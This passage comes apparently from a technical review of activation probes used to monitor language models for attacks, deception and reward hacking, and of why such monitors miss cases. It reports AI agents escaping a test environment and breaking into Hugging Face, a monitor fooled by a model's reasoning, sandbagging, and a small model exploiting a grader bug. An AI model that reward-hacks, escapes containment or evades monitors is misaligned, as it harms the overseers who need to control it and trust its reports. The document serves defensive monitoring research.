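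Kramár and colleagues also combine the nine columns into a weighted error, which was 2.0% for Flash, 2.5% for AlphaEvolve and 2.6% for rolling attention. These totals are hard to rely on, and the separate error rates are safer to use. Applying the stated weights to the linear mean probe's results gives about 12%, but the paper reports 6.2%. The text also states that one probe outperformed all the language models, but Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in the paper's results.

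An ordinary held-out test would not have revealed that the attention probe missed 88% of long attacks. When Kramár and colleagues trained and tested the designs on the same public datasets, using Gemma 2 9B, the attention probe had a median AUROC of about 0.98, level with AlphaEvolve. These tests used different tasks and a different model, but someone choosing a design from the scores alone would have had no reason to avoid the attention probe.

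### One threshold for every condition

Researchers can choose the best threshold for each test set, but operators usually can't, because live requests aren't labelled by the test set they resemble. An operator could set separate thresholds for long inputs or multi-turn conversations, since both are visible, but disguised attacks are not. Each extra threshold also requires labelled examples from the condition it covers.

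Kramár and colleagues chose one threshold per probe and kept it for all nine test sets. They set it using validation data made up of short attacks and ordinary requests unrelated to coding, then tested on coding requests. The validation data also had no long prompts or multi-turn conversations, so the error rates on test sets with those features show how a probe performs when an operator encounters conditions that weren't used to set its threshold.

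As in the earlier example of shifted activations, AUROC can't reveal this kind of failure. A new threshold fixed the problem there, but no single threshold works if different conditions shift the scores in opposite directions. In the following invented example, harmless and attack scores each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and their averages are always 4 apart. The operator flags every score above 2.5.

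| Condition | Average harmless score | Average attack score | AUROC | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 0 | 4 | 0.998 | 93% | 0.6% |
| Scores shift up by 3 | 3 | 7 | 0.998 | nearly 100% | 69% |
| Scores shift down by 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.998 | 7% | nearly 0% |

The threshold is useful only in the first row. If we pool equal numbers of examples from the three conditions, the AUROC falls to 0.84, because some harmless requests from the second condition score higher than attacks from the third. A similar shift in scores probably explains why Tsatsos's transferred probes flagged more harmless prompts on distilled models.

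The linear mean probe's 99% miss rate could also be partly due to the choice of threshold. Dilution pushes all long prompts towards the same low score, but attacks might still score slightly higher than harmless prompts. Error rates at one threshold can't show whether they do, so reporting both those rates and the AUROC for each condition is useful.

### When almost every request is harmless

Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of which are attacks. A probe catches 95% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%. It raises

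- 0.95 × 100 = 95 true alarms, and
- 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false alarms.

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags (0.94%) are right. The probe has still been useful, because attacks are about 94 times as common among flagged requests as in the whole traffic. But blocking every flagged request would block about 105 harmless requests for each attack stopped.

A second check can be slower and more expensive because it reads only the flagged 1% of requests. With the error rates in the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash would confirm about 87 of the 95 real attacks. Its error rate on ordinary coding requests is 0.3%. If it also confirmed 0.3% of the false alarms, 30 would remain and 74% of the final flags would be correct.

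That estimate is probably too optimistic, because harmless requests that the probe wrongly flags are likely to be difficult to classify. Flash's error rate on short security questions was 14.1%. If it wrongly confirmed the same share of the probe's false alarms, about 1,400 would remain and only 6% of the final flags would be correct. The value of the second stage therefore depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first, so the two need to be tested together.

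Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade, in which the probe accepts requests with very low scores, flags those with very high scores and sends the rest to Flash. The cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. However, the error bars are wide, and the paper gives the share of requests sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The cascade also misses any attack that gets a very low score from the probe, because the request never reaches Flash.

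Choosing the threshold means deciding how many false alarms to accept for each additional attack caught. Kramár and colleagues gave the false positive rate on ordinary requests a weight of 50 and the miss rate a weight of 5. With 100 attacks in a million requests, one missed attack adds 5/100 to the weighted total and one false alarm adds 50/999,900, so a missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. They first gave misses a weight of 1, which made a missed attack count as much as about 200 false alarms, but raised it because the probes missed too many attacks.

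After the weight changed, the rolling attention probe flagged 0.7% of short coding requests, up from 0.2%, and missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, down from 39%. Some of the difference may come from using another copy of the probe, since Kramár and colleagues trained 100 copies from different random starts and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on the validation data.

### What developers have disclosed

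Kramár and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's results informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. The reported error rates come from test sets rather than the deployed system. The cyber tests cover only one model, so they don't show whether a probe would still work after an update to Gemini.

*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Activation probes are the first layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, after which people respond. OpenAI expanded the system after an incident in July, when its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

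According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a news report on the post, OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as many cases as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. The company is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI sends traffic from reinforcement learning runs for frontier models and from internal use of the coding agent Codex straight to the reviewer, without using the probes.

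OpenAI's headline results are for the whole monitoring system, not the probes alone. When the company replayed the July incident, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In September, the monitors detected a real escape during a training run within 15 minutes. Diario TI notes that nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of the replay. OpenAI also knew about the incident when it expanded the system, so the replay is weak evidence that the system would detect new kinds of incident. The probes may have contributed nothing to the September detection, because some training runs don't use them.

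OpenAI's post has sections on tests with recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic, and red-teaming. Error rates for the probes alone, broken down by task, model version or reasoning mode, are hard to find in public accounts. Diario TI (2026) compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by 30 October about monitoring their internal agents. It mentions activation probes only for OpenAI and gives no error rates for them. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), an earlier paper from OpenAI's interpretability team, tested probes on data that differed from their training data, but its results are evidence about methods rather than the probes now in use.

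Other claims are also difficult to check. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that combining probes with classifiers can reduce cost and errors, and discusses Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ alongside the Gemini study. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by Bergen and colleagues, claims that probes can detect reward hacking in real time at scale. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so its detection claims need an outside audit before an operator relies on them.

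Developers may soon rely more on probes. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage, apparently from OpenAI, that describes a decline in how well monitors can use the written reasoning of the company's GPT-6 Astra model. The passage lists activation-based methods among the alternatives under investigation.

### What live traffic can and cannot show

Production traffic contains the real mix of requests, including kinds that nobody thought to put in a test set. Running a probe on this traffic also shows how many alarms reviewers have to handle. Since nearly all requests are harmless, the share a probe flags is close to its false positive rate. In the example above, the probe flags 1.009% of requests and has a false positive rate of 1%.

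Live use can also expose failures unrelated to the probe's accuracy. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring in July and August 2026. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored between May and July may have gone unreviewed. If a monitor detects 95% of the misbehaviour in the traffic it reviews, but 10% of traffic goes unreviewed, it detects 85.5% overall, assuming that misbehaviour is equally common in reviewed and unreviewed traffic.

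The detection rate is much harder to measure because nobody knows how many attacks the probe missed. Reviewers can label the flagged requests, but they would have to search the other 990,000 for missed attacks. If the probe misses five attacks in a million requests, a random 5% sample, like the one OpenAI takes, has only a 23% chance of including any of them. If it misses 58, there is still a 5% chance that the sample contains none. An operator with 95 confirmed attacks and no missed attacks in the sample therefore couldn't confidently rule out a detection rate as low as 95/153, or 62%. More traffic would narrow the range, but only if the probe, the model and its users stayed much the same.

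OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next. It adds that the findings may not apply elsewhere because OpenAI's internal traffic reflects how its own researchers work.

Even a random sample gets reliable labels only if the reviewer is reliable. In an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, METR found that a monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning and about 50% when it didn't, according to Diario TI. The reasoning may have led the monitor to classify the actions as justified. If an operator labeled a sample using the monitor with access to the reasoning, most of the actions that the monitor without access would have flagged would be labeled harmless, and a probe that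 didn't flag them would appear to have missed almost nothing.

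## Attempts to make probes transfer

Every remedy for poor transfer is designed for a particular cause of failure. For example, correcting for a rotation of the activations won't help a probe that detects the prompt instead of the lie. Earlier sections described adding varied writing styles to the training data and combining token scores differently on long inputs. The table lists four other remedies.

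| Assumed cause of failure | Remedy | What it needs from the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts differ between environments | Train on several environments together | Nothing |
| The probe uses directions that matter only in its training data | Restrict it to selected directions | Labels, or nothing, depending on how the directions are selected |
| Further training moved the activations | Rebuild the probe from activations of the same texts | Activations of those texts, without labels |
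| Different kinds of deception are different properties | Build a probe for each kind | Knowledge of which kind to expect |

### Training on several environments together

Pooled training relies on shortcuts varying between environments while the property stays the same. An invented example with two numbers per activation shows when it works. The first number carries the property and averages 1 for lies and −1 for honest answers in every environment. The second carries a shortcut. It averages 2 for lies and −2 for honest answers in environment A, and the signs are reversed in environment B. Both numbers have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.

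The difference between the class averages is (2, 4) in A and (2, −4) in B. A probe trained on A has weights proportional to (1, 2), so it relies mostly on the shortcut. With equal amounts of data from A and B, the pooled difference is (2, 0) and the shortcut cancels. Pooling does not remove a shortcut that has the same sign in both environments.

| Shortcut in A and B | Training data | Weights | AUROC on A | AUROC on B | AUROC where the shortcut is absent |
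|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite signs | A | (1, 2) | 0.999 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Opposite signs | A and B | (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Same sign | A and B | (1, 2) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.74 |

The pooled probe in the second row scores lower on A because it no longer uses a feature that predicts the label there. Even the leave-one-dataset-out test that Fomin used would not reveal the problem in the third row, because a probe trained on A alone would score 0.999 on B.

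*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves the geometric rule behind the inverted score. If a probe is a unit vector along the difference between class averages in one context, the gap between the classes along the probe in a second context equals the length of the second context's difference times the cosine of the angle between the two differences. Here the differences are (2, 4) and (2, −4), which each have length 4.47 and have a cosine of −0.6 between them, so the gap is −2.68 standard deviations and the AUROC is 0.03.

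Whether the shortcut cancels also depends on how evenly the environments are split between its two directions. If it points one way in two environments and the opposite way in a third, a difference-of-averages probe gets weights proportional to (3, 2) and scores only 0.35 on the third. Linear discriminant analysis, which gives less weight to features that vary a lot within a class, would score 0.84 there.

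### An early test with more than 40 datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried pooling on a large scale in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They assembled 49 datasets covering 17 tasks and trained probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers. They kept three tasks for testing: short-answer questions, summarisation and sentence completion. The table shows average accuracy for LLaMA2-7b-chat on the eight datasets from those tasks, where guessing would give 50%.

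| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from the other 14 tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The same, plus other datasets from the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| The same, plus training examples from the test dataset | 79.1% | 71.6% |

The logistic probe trained on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on held-out questions from that dataset, so its near-chance accuracy elsewhere was a severe failure to transfer. Training on pooled datasets recovered much of the lost accuracy. Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added tasks, while 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of the training data mattered more than the amount.

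The improvement is modest. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 64.8%, about five points below the pooled probes. The pooled data may also contain a common shortcut. GPT-4-turbo wrote the false answers for most text-generation datasets, so a probe could do well by detecting GPT-4-turbo's writing. This can't explain all of the pooled probes' performance, because they still averaged 66% and 68% on the sentence-completion datasets, which come with their own wrong endings. But it might explain part of the jump in the last row of the table, where more than half of the logistic probe's gain came from the two summarisation datasets.

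The earlier results with deception probes fit the invented example, in which pooling environments helps only if the shortcut does not work the same way in all of them. Al Zami and colleagues pooled five datasets with different prompts and formats, which improved transfer to a sixth. Moustafa and colleagues pooled three types of lie that shared a source and format, and saw no such benefit.

### Restricting the probe to selected components

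In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested whether a probe transfers better when it can use only a few principal components of the activations, which are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They trained probes on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 231 role-play replies, 172 of them deceptive. The three test sets covered a trader's reports that may hide insider trading, the trader's answers when asked to confirm that no insider trading took place, and sandbagging.

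They computed the components from the role-play activations and kept the top 100. Probes trained on each test set using only these components scored at least 0.936 on the two insider-trading sets and 0.869 on sandbagging, so the components contained enough information. They then chose smaller sets of components in two ways.

The greedy method starts with no components. At each step it tries every remaining component, trains a probe on the role-play data, and adds the component that most improves the AUROC on labelled test-set examples. It stops when no addition raises the AUROC by more than 0.001. Yoo and Skapars scored the result on a held-out fifth of the test set. The method chose 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the test set.

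The other method used no data from the test sets. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. It described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs.

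| Test set | Probe on full activations | Components chosen with test-set labels | Components chosen by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-trading report | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 |

GPT-5-mini's selection closed 78% of the gap to the greedy method on the insider-trading reports and 25% on sandbagging. The methods differed little on the third test set because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874.

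Yoo and Skapars interpret the greedy result as evidence that a small transferable subspace exists, and they call it an upper bound on transfer. But choosing components with test-set labels is a form of training on the test set. Suppose all 100 components separate honest from deceptive replies in the test set, but training on the role-play data gives each one a weight with a random sign. About 50 weights would then have the right sign by chance, and a search that keeps some of those would produce a good probe even if the two datasets had nothing in common. Scoring on held-out examples doesn't prevent this, because the same signs are right for those examples too. Repeating the search with shuffled role-play labels would measure the effect, but they don't report such a test.

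Two of their other results suggest that the signs of the weights matter. When they picked the components that best separated the sandbagging classes and then fitted the weights on role-play data, the AUROC was below chance, so many of those weights must have had the wrong sign. Also, only five components were chosen for more than one of the three test sets, while random selections of the same sizes would share about four.

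The selection by GPT-5-mini is better evidence of transfer because it didn't use the test labels. Still, the selected directions may not represent deception. One of the top-rated components contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, which may reflect simple negation, according to GPT-5-mini's explanation. Denials also produced misleading scores in the knowledge-report dataset described earlier. The experiment used only one model and one training set.

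### Rebuilding a probe from a few activations

Pooling and component selection try to find a better direction in a fixed model. If further training has moved the activations, the old direction may have been a good one that now needs new coordinates. Leask and Al Moubayed write a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as 10 model activations while keeping its performance on the task:

**d** = c₁**a**₁ + c₂**a**₂ + … + cₖ**a**ₖ,

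where each **a** is the activation for a known text. If the model changes, an operator can run the same texts through it again and combine the new activations with the old coefficients.

For example, let **a**₁ = (3, 1) and **a**₂ = (1, 1), with coefficients 0.5 and −0.5. Their weighted sum gives the direction (1, 0). A 90° rotation turns the two activations into (−1, 3) and (−1, 1), and the same coefficients give (0, 1), which is the original direction rotated by 90°. Because the coefficients sum to zero, adding the same vector to every activation would leave the direction unchanged.

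Uneven stretching is harder to handle. If the model's second number becomes ten times as large, the second entry of **d** also grows tenfold, so its contribution to the dot product grows a hundredfold. One solution is to score an activation **h** by **d**ᵀΣ⁻¹**h**, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If a linear change M turns **h** into M**h**, then

(M**d**)ᵀ(MΣMᵀ)⁻¹(M**h**) = **d**ᵀΣ⁻¹**h**,

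so the score stays the same for any M that can be undone.

Leask and Al Moubayed report that their probes are invariant to affine transformations, which combine a linear change with a shift. They found that simple affine transformations partly explain, in some cases, why a base model's probe does poorly on a fine-tuned model. They conclude that fine-tuning changed the structure of the representations less than other methods had indicated. Their method grew out of an idea similar to the one in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025), which built a dictionary of activations by adding those that the existing entries could not reconstruct well.

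Many fine-tuned models don't need this repair. Tsatsos applied the base models' probes unchanged, even standardising activations with the base model's means and standard deviations, and AUROC fell by at most 0.015. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7b-chat to judge truthfulness on their pooled data, the old logistic probe's accuracy rose from 69.2% to 75.2%. Rebuilding the direction is useful when the old weights fail but a refitted probe works. However, it also preserves whatever the original probe learned, including shortcuts.

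### Separate probes for separate kinds of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), at the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, built a separate probe for each of 16 kinds of deception instead of a single deception probe. The kinds come from a published taxonomy and include white lies, bluffs, evasion and forgery. For each one, they wrote an honest and a dishonest system prompt, placed the same factual statements after both, and trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B to tell the prompts apart. Their paper, *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, is the first version of *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*.

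The probes were tested on ten datasets: five parts of the MASK benchmark, three datasets from Liars' Bench, a sandbagging dataset, and AI Liar, a set of fictional scenarios in which the model has a reason to lie.

| Probe | Mean AUROC on the ten datasets | How Natarajan and colleagues chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Default instructions | 0.689 | In advance |
| Best average probe | 0.721 | With 150 labelled examples from three of the datasets, which they then left out of the test |
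| Best targeted probe for each dataset | 0.797 | By running every targeted probe and keeping the highest score |

Choosing the best probe for each dataset gives 0.797, which is 0.076 higher than using one probe for all of them. But 0.797 is an upper bound on what an operator could get by choosing among these probes, because the choice used the test labels. An operator who doesn't know which replies are deceptive can't tell which probe ranks them best.

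Picking the highest score also picks up luck. AI Liar has 27 honest and 27 deceptive examples. The AUROC of a useless probe on m positive and n negative examples has a standard deviation of

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)),

which is 0.079 here. The best of 16 independent useless probes would therefore score about 0.64 on average. The real effect is smaller, because many of the targeted probes give similar scores and most of the datasets are larger.

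Luck explains at most part of the gain. In a later check, Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, chose the best targeted probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. The choice is therefore fairly stable within a dataset, but making it still requires labels from that dataset.

They also tested whether knowing the kind of deception in advance is enough. They generated a dataset for each of the 16 kinds, and the matching probe ranked in the top three on 8 of them, compared with 3 expected by chance. It beat the default probe on 12. The prompts in these datasets again included instructions to deceive or not to, though in different words from the training prompts. A probe that detects such instructions would do well on these datasets, so the results are weaker evidence about deception the model was not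 told to carry out.

Running all the targeted probes together would avoid having to choose among them, but it would produce more false alarms. If each of 16 probes independently flagged 1% of honest replies, together they would flag about 15%. Reducing these false alarms would require a stricter threshold for each probe, which would lower the detection rate.

The current version still supports the claim that the system prompt matters most. It keeps the first version's finding that the choice of prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance across 2,000 probes, and adds a similar result of 71.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. The layer accounted for 2.7%, the set of training facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%.

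These percentages depend on the options the researchers compared. Natarajan and colleagues tried dozens of prompt pairs but only three layers, and all the training sets contained short factual statements. Including very early layers would probably have raised the layer's share. The result shows that prompts deserve attention when building this kind of probe, but varied training data might still help, since none of the 2,000 probes was trained on realistic deception.

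### One property or many

Natarajan and colleagues conclude from the differences between datasets that developers should not look for a universal deception detector. Kumar goes further, arguing that no universal probe is possible. The opposing view is that the model represents something general, but probes trained on narrow data learn other features instead.

Ying and colleagues take a position between the two, arguing that general and specific truth directions coexist and that a probe trained on one dataset finds a mixture of them. Their main evidence is that one probe trained on all their datasets works on all of them, even though pairwise transfer often fails. This doesn't settle whether general directions exist, because a single probe can also work by combining unrelated specific directions. Suppose lies average (1, 0) and honest answers (−1, 0) in one dataset, while in another they average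 (0, 1) and (0, −1), with the same noise as before. A probe trained on either dataset scores 0.5 on the other, but the probe (1, 1) scores 0.84 on both. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones.

A stricter test of a pooled probe is whether it works on a kind of lie absent from its training data. Al Zami and colleagues found that pooling improved performance on this test, which supports the view that narrow data caused much of the earlier failure. A probe that only combined unrelated directions would not be expected to work on the excluded dataset. However, a probe that relied on a shortcut common to all six datasets would also have transferred.

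To find directions specific to one domain, Ying and colleagues first trained probes on all domains together and removed those probes' directions from the activations. They then removed directions shared by only some of the domains and trained new probes on each domain separately. These probes were accurate on their own domain and close to chance on the others. This shows that information specific to each domain remains, but it could include shortcuts as well as separate kinds of truth.

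They then tested whether the directions affect the model's answers. On factual questions, pushing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations along the specific directions increased the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by about 5% on average, while pushing along the general direction reduced it by about 7%. The specific directions are probably more than artefacts of the datasets, but the effects are small, and the questions covered only factual knowledge.

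Comparing base and chat models gives better evidence that narrow data aren't the only cause. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic lies. With 70B Llama models, the AUROC was 0.74 for the base model and 0.62 for the chat model. The probes' training statements covered the same subjects for both, so the difference must come from the models themselves. The further training that produces a chat model may separate two kinds of falsehood that the base model represents more similarly.

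A third possibility is that the property is general but a linear probe can't read it reliably. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that a model can represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. The concepts then overlap, and recovering one of them requires a nonlinear method that assumes only a few are active at once. A linear probe could still work on one dataset, where few other concepts vary, but fail on another, where different ones interfere. Moustafa and colleagues' more complex probes also failed on the knowledge-report dataset, but those probes didn't use this kind of method, so their failure doesn't rule out this explanation.

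Failed transfer from one narrow dataset is therefore weak evidence that there is no single property to detect. The probes in Kumar's experiments had an easier feature to learn, the system prompt, so we would expect them to fail elsewhere whether or not a general deception direction exists. The case for several properties would be much stronger if probes trained on many kinds of lie, with no common prompt or format, failed on a new kind that a probe trained on that kind could detect. The targeted probes' scores suggest that the number of properties may be between one and sixteen. The probes fell into four groups, and in one group, the scores of six probes for differently named kinds of deception had pairwise correlations of 0.84 to 0.97.

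## How a transfer result is checked, reported and judged

The dispute over whether deception is one property or many rests on transfer scores, which can be misleading. A high score may come from memorised examples, the wording of the text, or a test set that almost any direction would separate, and there is a separate check for each.

### Probes that memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect probes that memorise their training data. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus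 its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network can memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence than the linear probe's 97.2% that ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

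*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes, but the method has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions whether a probe should lose credit for memorising, since learning words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a high score on the control task may not be due to the probe alone, because the representation could also help.

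Memorising labels doesn't help a probe on items it has never seen. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes models for the number of characters in a word, skips control tasks because all its test words were new. The same argument applies to a transfer test only if the two conditions share no items. If the same questions appear under two system prompts, a probe that memorised their labels could do well under both.

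Researchers can design a control for whatever they suspect the probe has memorised. Mehrafarin and Konstas gave each position in the reasoning a random label, shared by all activations there, so a probe could learn the labels only by working out the position. On their own tasks, the real probes also beat the shuffled-label controls described earlier, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

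### Whether the activations add anything to the words

Comparing a probe with a text-only classifier helps researchers avoid concluding that the probe has found something hidden when the answer was visible in the text. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, mostly exceeded 95% on the same task.

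GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless prompts from two of the datasets, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes had therefore relied heavily on phrasing.

The probes also failed on new datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B had 99.4% accuracy on its own data, but flagged 0.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 5.4% of the harmless prompts in Dolly. Since it flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones, a badly placed threshold probably doesn't fully explain the failure.

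A fair baseline needs access to all the text the model was given. Kumar compared his instructed-lie probes with a classifier based on word frequencies. The probes' AUROC was higher by 0.44 for the smallest model and 0.52 for the largest, which puts the text classifier at about 0.56 and 0.48. But the honest and deceptive halves of the dataset had different system prompts, so a classifier given those prompts would have scored 1. His classifier evidently wasn't given them, while the model's activations could contain information from them. The comparison therefore shows that the probes outperform a classifier based on the words of the reply, but they may be detecting only the instruction to lie.

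Researchers have to run the baseline through the same transfer test as the probe. Most of Tsatsos's probes had a smaller lead over the text-only classifier on OR-Bench than on XSTest. Goyal and colleagues found that access to a model's internals generally helped detect new kinds of lie, but the performance gap between kinds seen in training and new kinds widened as access grew. Researchers can also match the two classes on a feature they suspect the probe relies on. When *Rift* matched them on prompt length, transfer between languages stayed intact but transfer between model families weakened.

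For accuracy, the simplest baseline is to always guess the test set's more common class. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a 3×3 matrix of correctness probes against this baseline and also includes a text-only transfer control. Llama's probes beat the baseline by 18.9 percentage points on their own datasets and 15.2 on the others. Gemma's probes also beat it on their own datasets, but on average fell below it after transfer.

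### A reward hack that anyone could check

When a program can verify the output, a probe should be compared with that program. A solo researcher tested this in 2026 by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems. The grader had a planted bug that made it accept both the right answer and the number you get by treating every minus sign as a plus.

At first the model never found the bug, so training had nothing to reinforce. The researcher then printed the wrong answer in the prompt as a hint, added an example that copied it, and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the hint every time and its true accuracy had fallen from 0.64 to 0.

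The researcher split the model's answers by prompt and trained probes to separate hacked answers from honest ones.

| Detector | Score |
|---|---|
| Does the answer match the hint? | 100% accuracy |
| Probe on the answer's average activation, best layer | AUROC 0.998 |
| Size of the answer | AUROC 0.98 |
| Model's probability for its own output | AUROC 0.91 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt, before any answer | AUROC 0.565 |
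| Probe trained on shuffled labels | AUROC 0.54 |

The shuffled-label control rules out memorisation, so the probe detected something real. But a simple text match detected it perfectly, and the probe gave almost no warning before the model answered.

The researcher then tried to produce a better-disguised hack by rewarding only answers that showed at least four steps of working. The model reasoned honestly instead of faking the steps, and its true accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91. This was a single run with a very small model, so it can't show how stronger models would behave, but it shows that a probe can have an AUROC of 0.998 and no practical value. The obvious place to look for practical value is in tasks where no program can check the answer.

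### Two meanings of chance

A permutation test asks whether a score could arise if the labels had nothing to do with the activations. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses one that allows for picking the best of 29 layers. It randomly swaps "true" and "false" within each pair of statements, reruns the whole procedure including the layer search, and records the highest AUROC. With B repetitions, the p-value is

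p = (1 + number of repetitions that match or beat the real score) / (B + 1).

None of the 200 repetitions reached the real score, so p was 1/201, or about 0.005.

A random-direction test checks whether the probe's direction does better than an arbitrary one. A probe can fail this test even if the permutation test gives a tiny p-value. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, lies average (3, 0), honest answers average (−3, 0), and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A direction at an angle φ to the first axis then has an AUROC of Φ(6 cos φ / √2), which is above 0.9 for 40% of all directions and below 0.1 for another 40%. A probe trained on something irrelevant would therefore have a 40% chance of scoring above 0.9.

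Such extremes are more common than they would be if activations varied equally in all of their thousands of dimensions, because most of the variation is in far fewer. When Al Zami and colleagues tested random directions on false denials of knowledge, they did almost as well as a trained probe.

### An AUROC of 0.98 with little evidence behind it

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) shows how much these checks can change a conclusion. Some fact-checking systems have a language model split a passage into separate claims, then verify each one. Yen tested whether the model would replace a fact in the passage with one from memory, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and biographies of 176 well-known people, each with one year altered. When instructed to correct errors, the model contradicted the passage from memory in 4.3% of its claims. Under five other instructions, it did so in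 0.2% to 0.5% of claims.

Yen then asked whether this was the same process as a conflict researchers had already studied. In the NQ-Swap dataset, the text accompanying a question contains a wrong answer in place of the right one. Yen trained probes on 852 activations from this dataset and applied them unchanged to the biography claims, at each of 21 layers.

The first of the two main comparisons was between faithful claims and 67 claims made from memory that contradicted the passage. The second used only claims made under the correcting instruction, and compared 108 that restored the original year with 62 that copied the altered one. The table shows six of the layers. Its last column gives the AUROC that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded.

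| Layer | Contradicting or faithful | Restored or copied year | Random directions, restored or copied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 19 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 28 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The maximum scores, 0.94 and 0.98, suggest strong transfer, and a permutation test across layers gave p = 0.0005 for both, the lowest value possible with 2,000 permutations. With 108 and 62 examples, a score unrelated to the labels would fall between about 0.41 and 0.59 in 95% of cases. Random directions at layer 28 varied far more, with 95% of them scoring between 0.09 and 0.91. Judged against that range, the 0.91 at layer 19 is unremarkable, and so is the 0.18 at layer 11, which might otherwise pass for inverted transfer.

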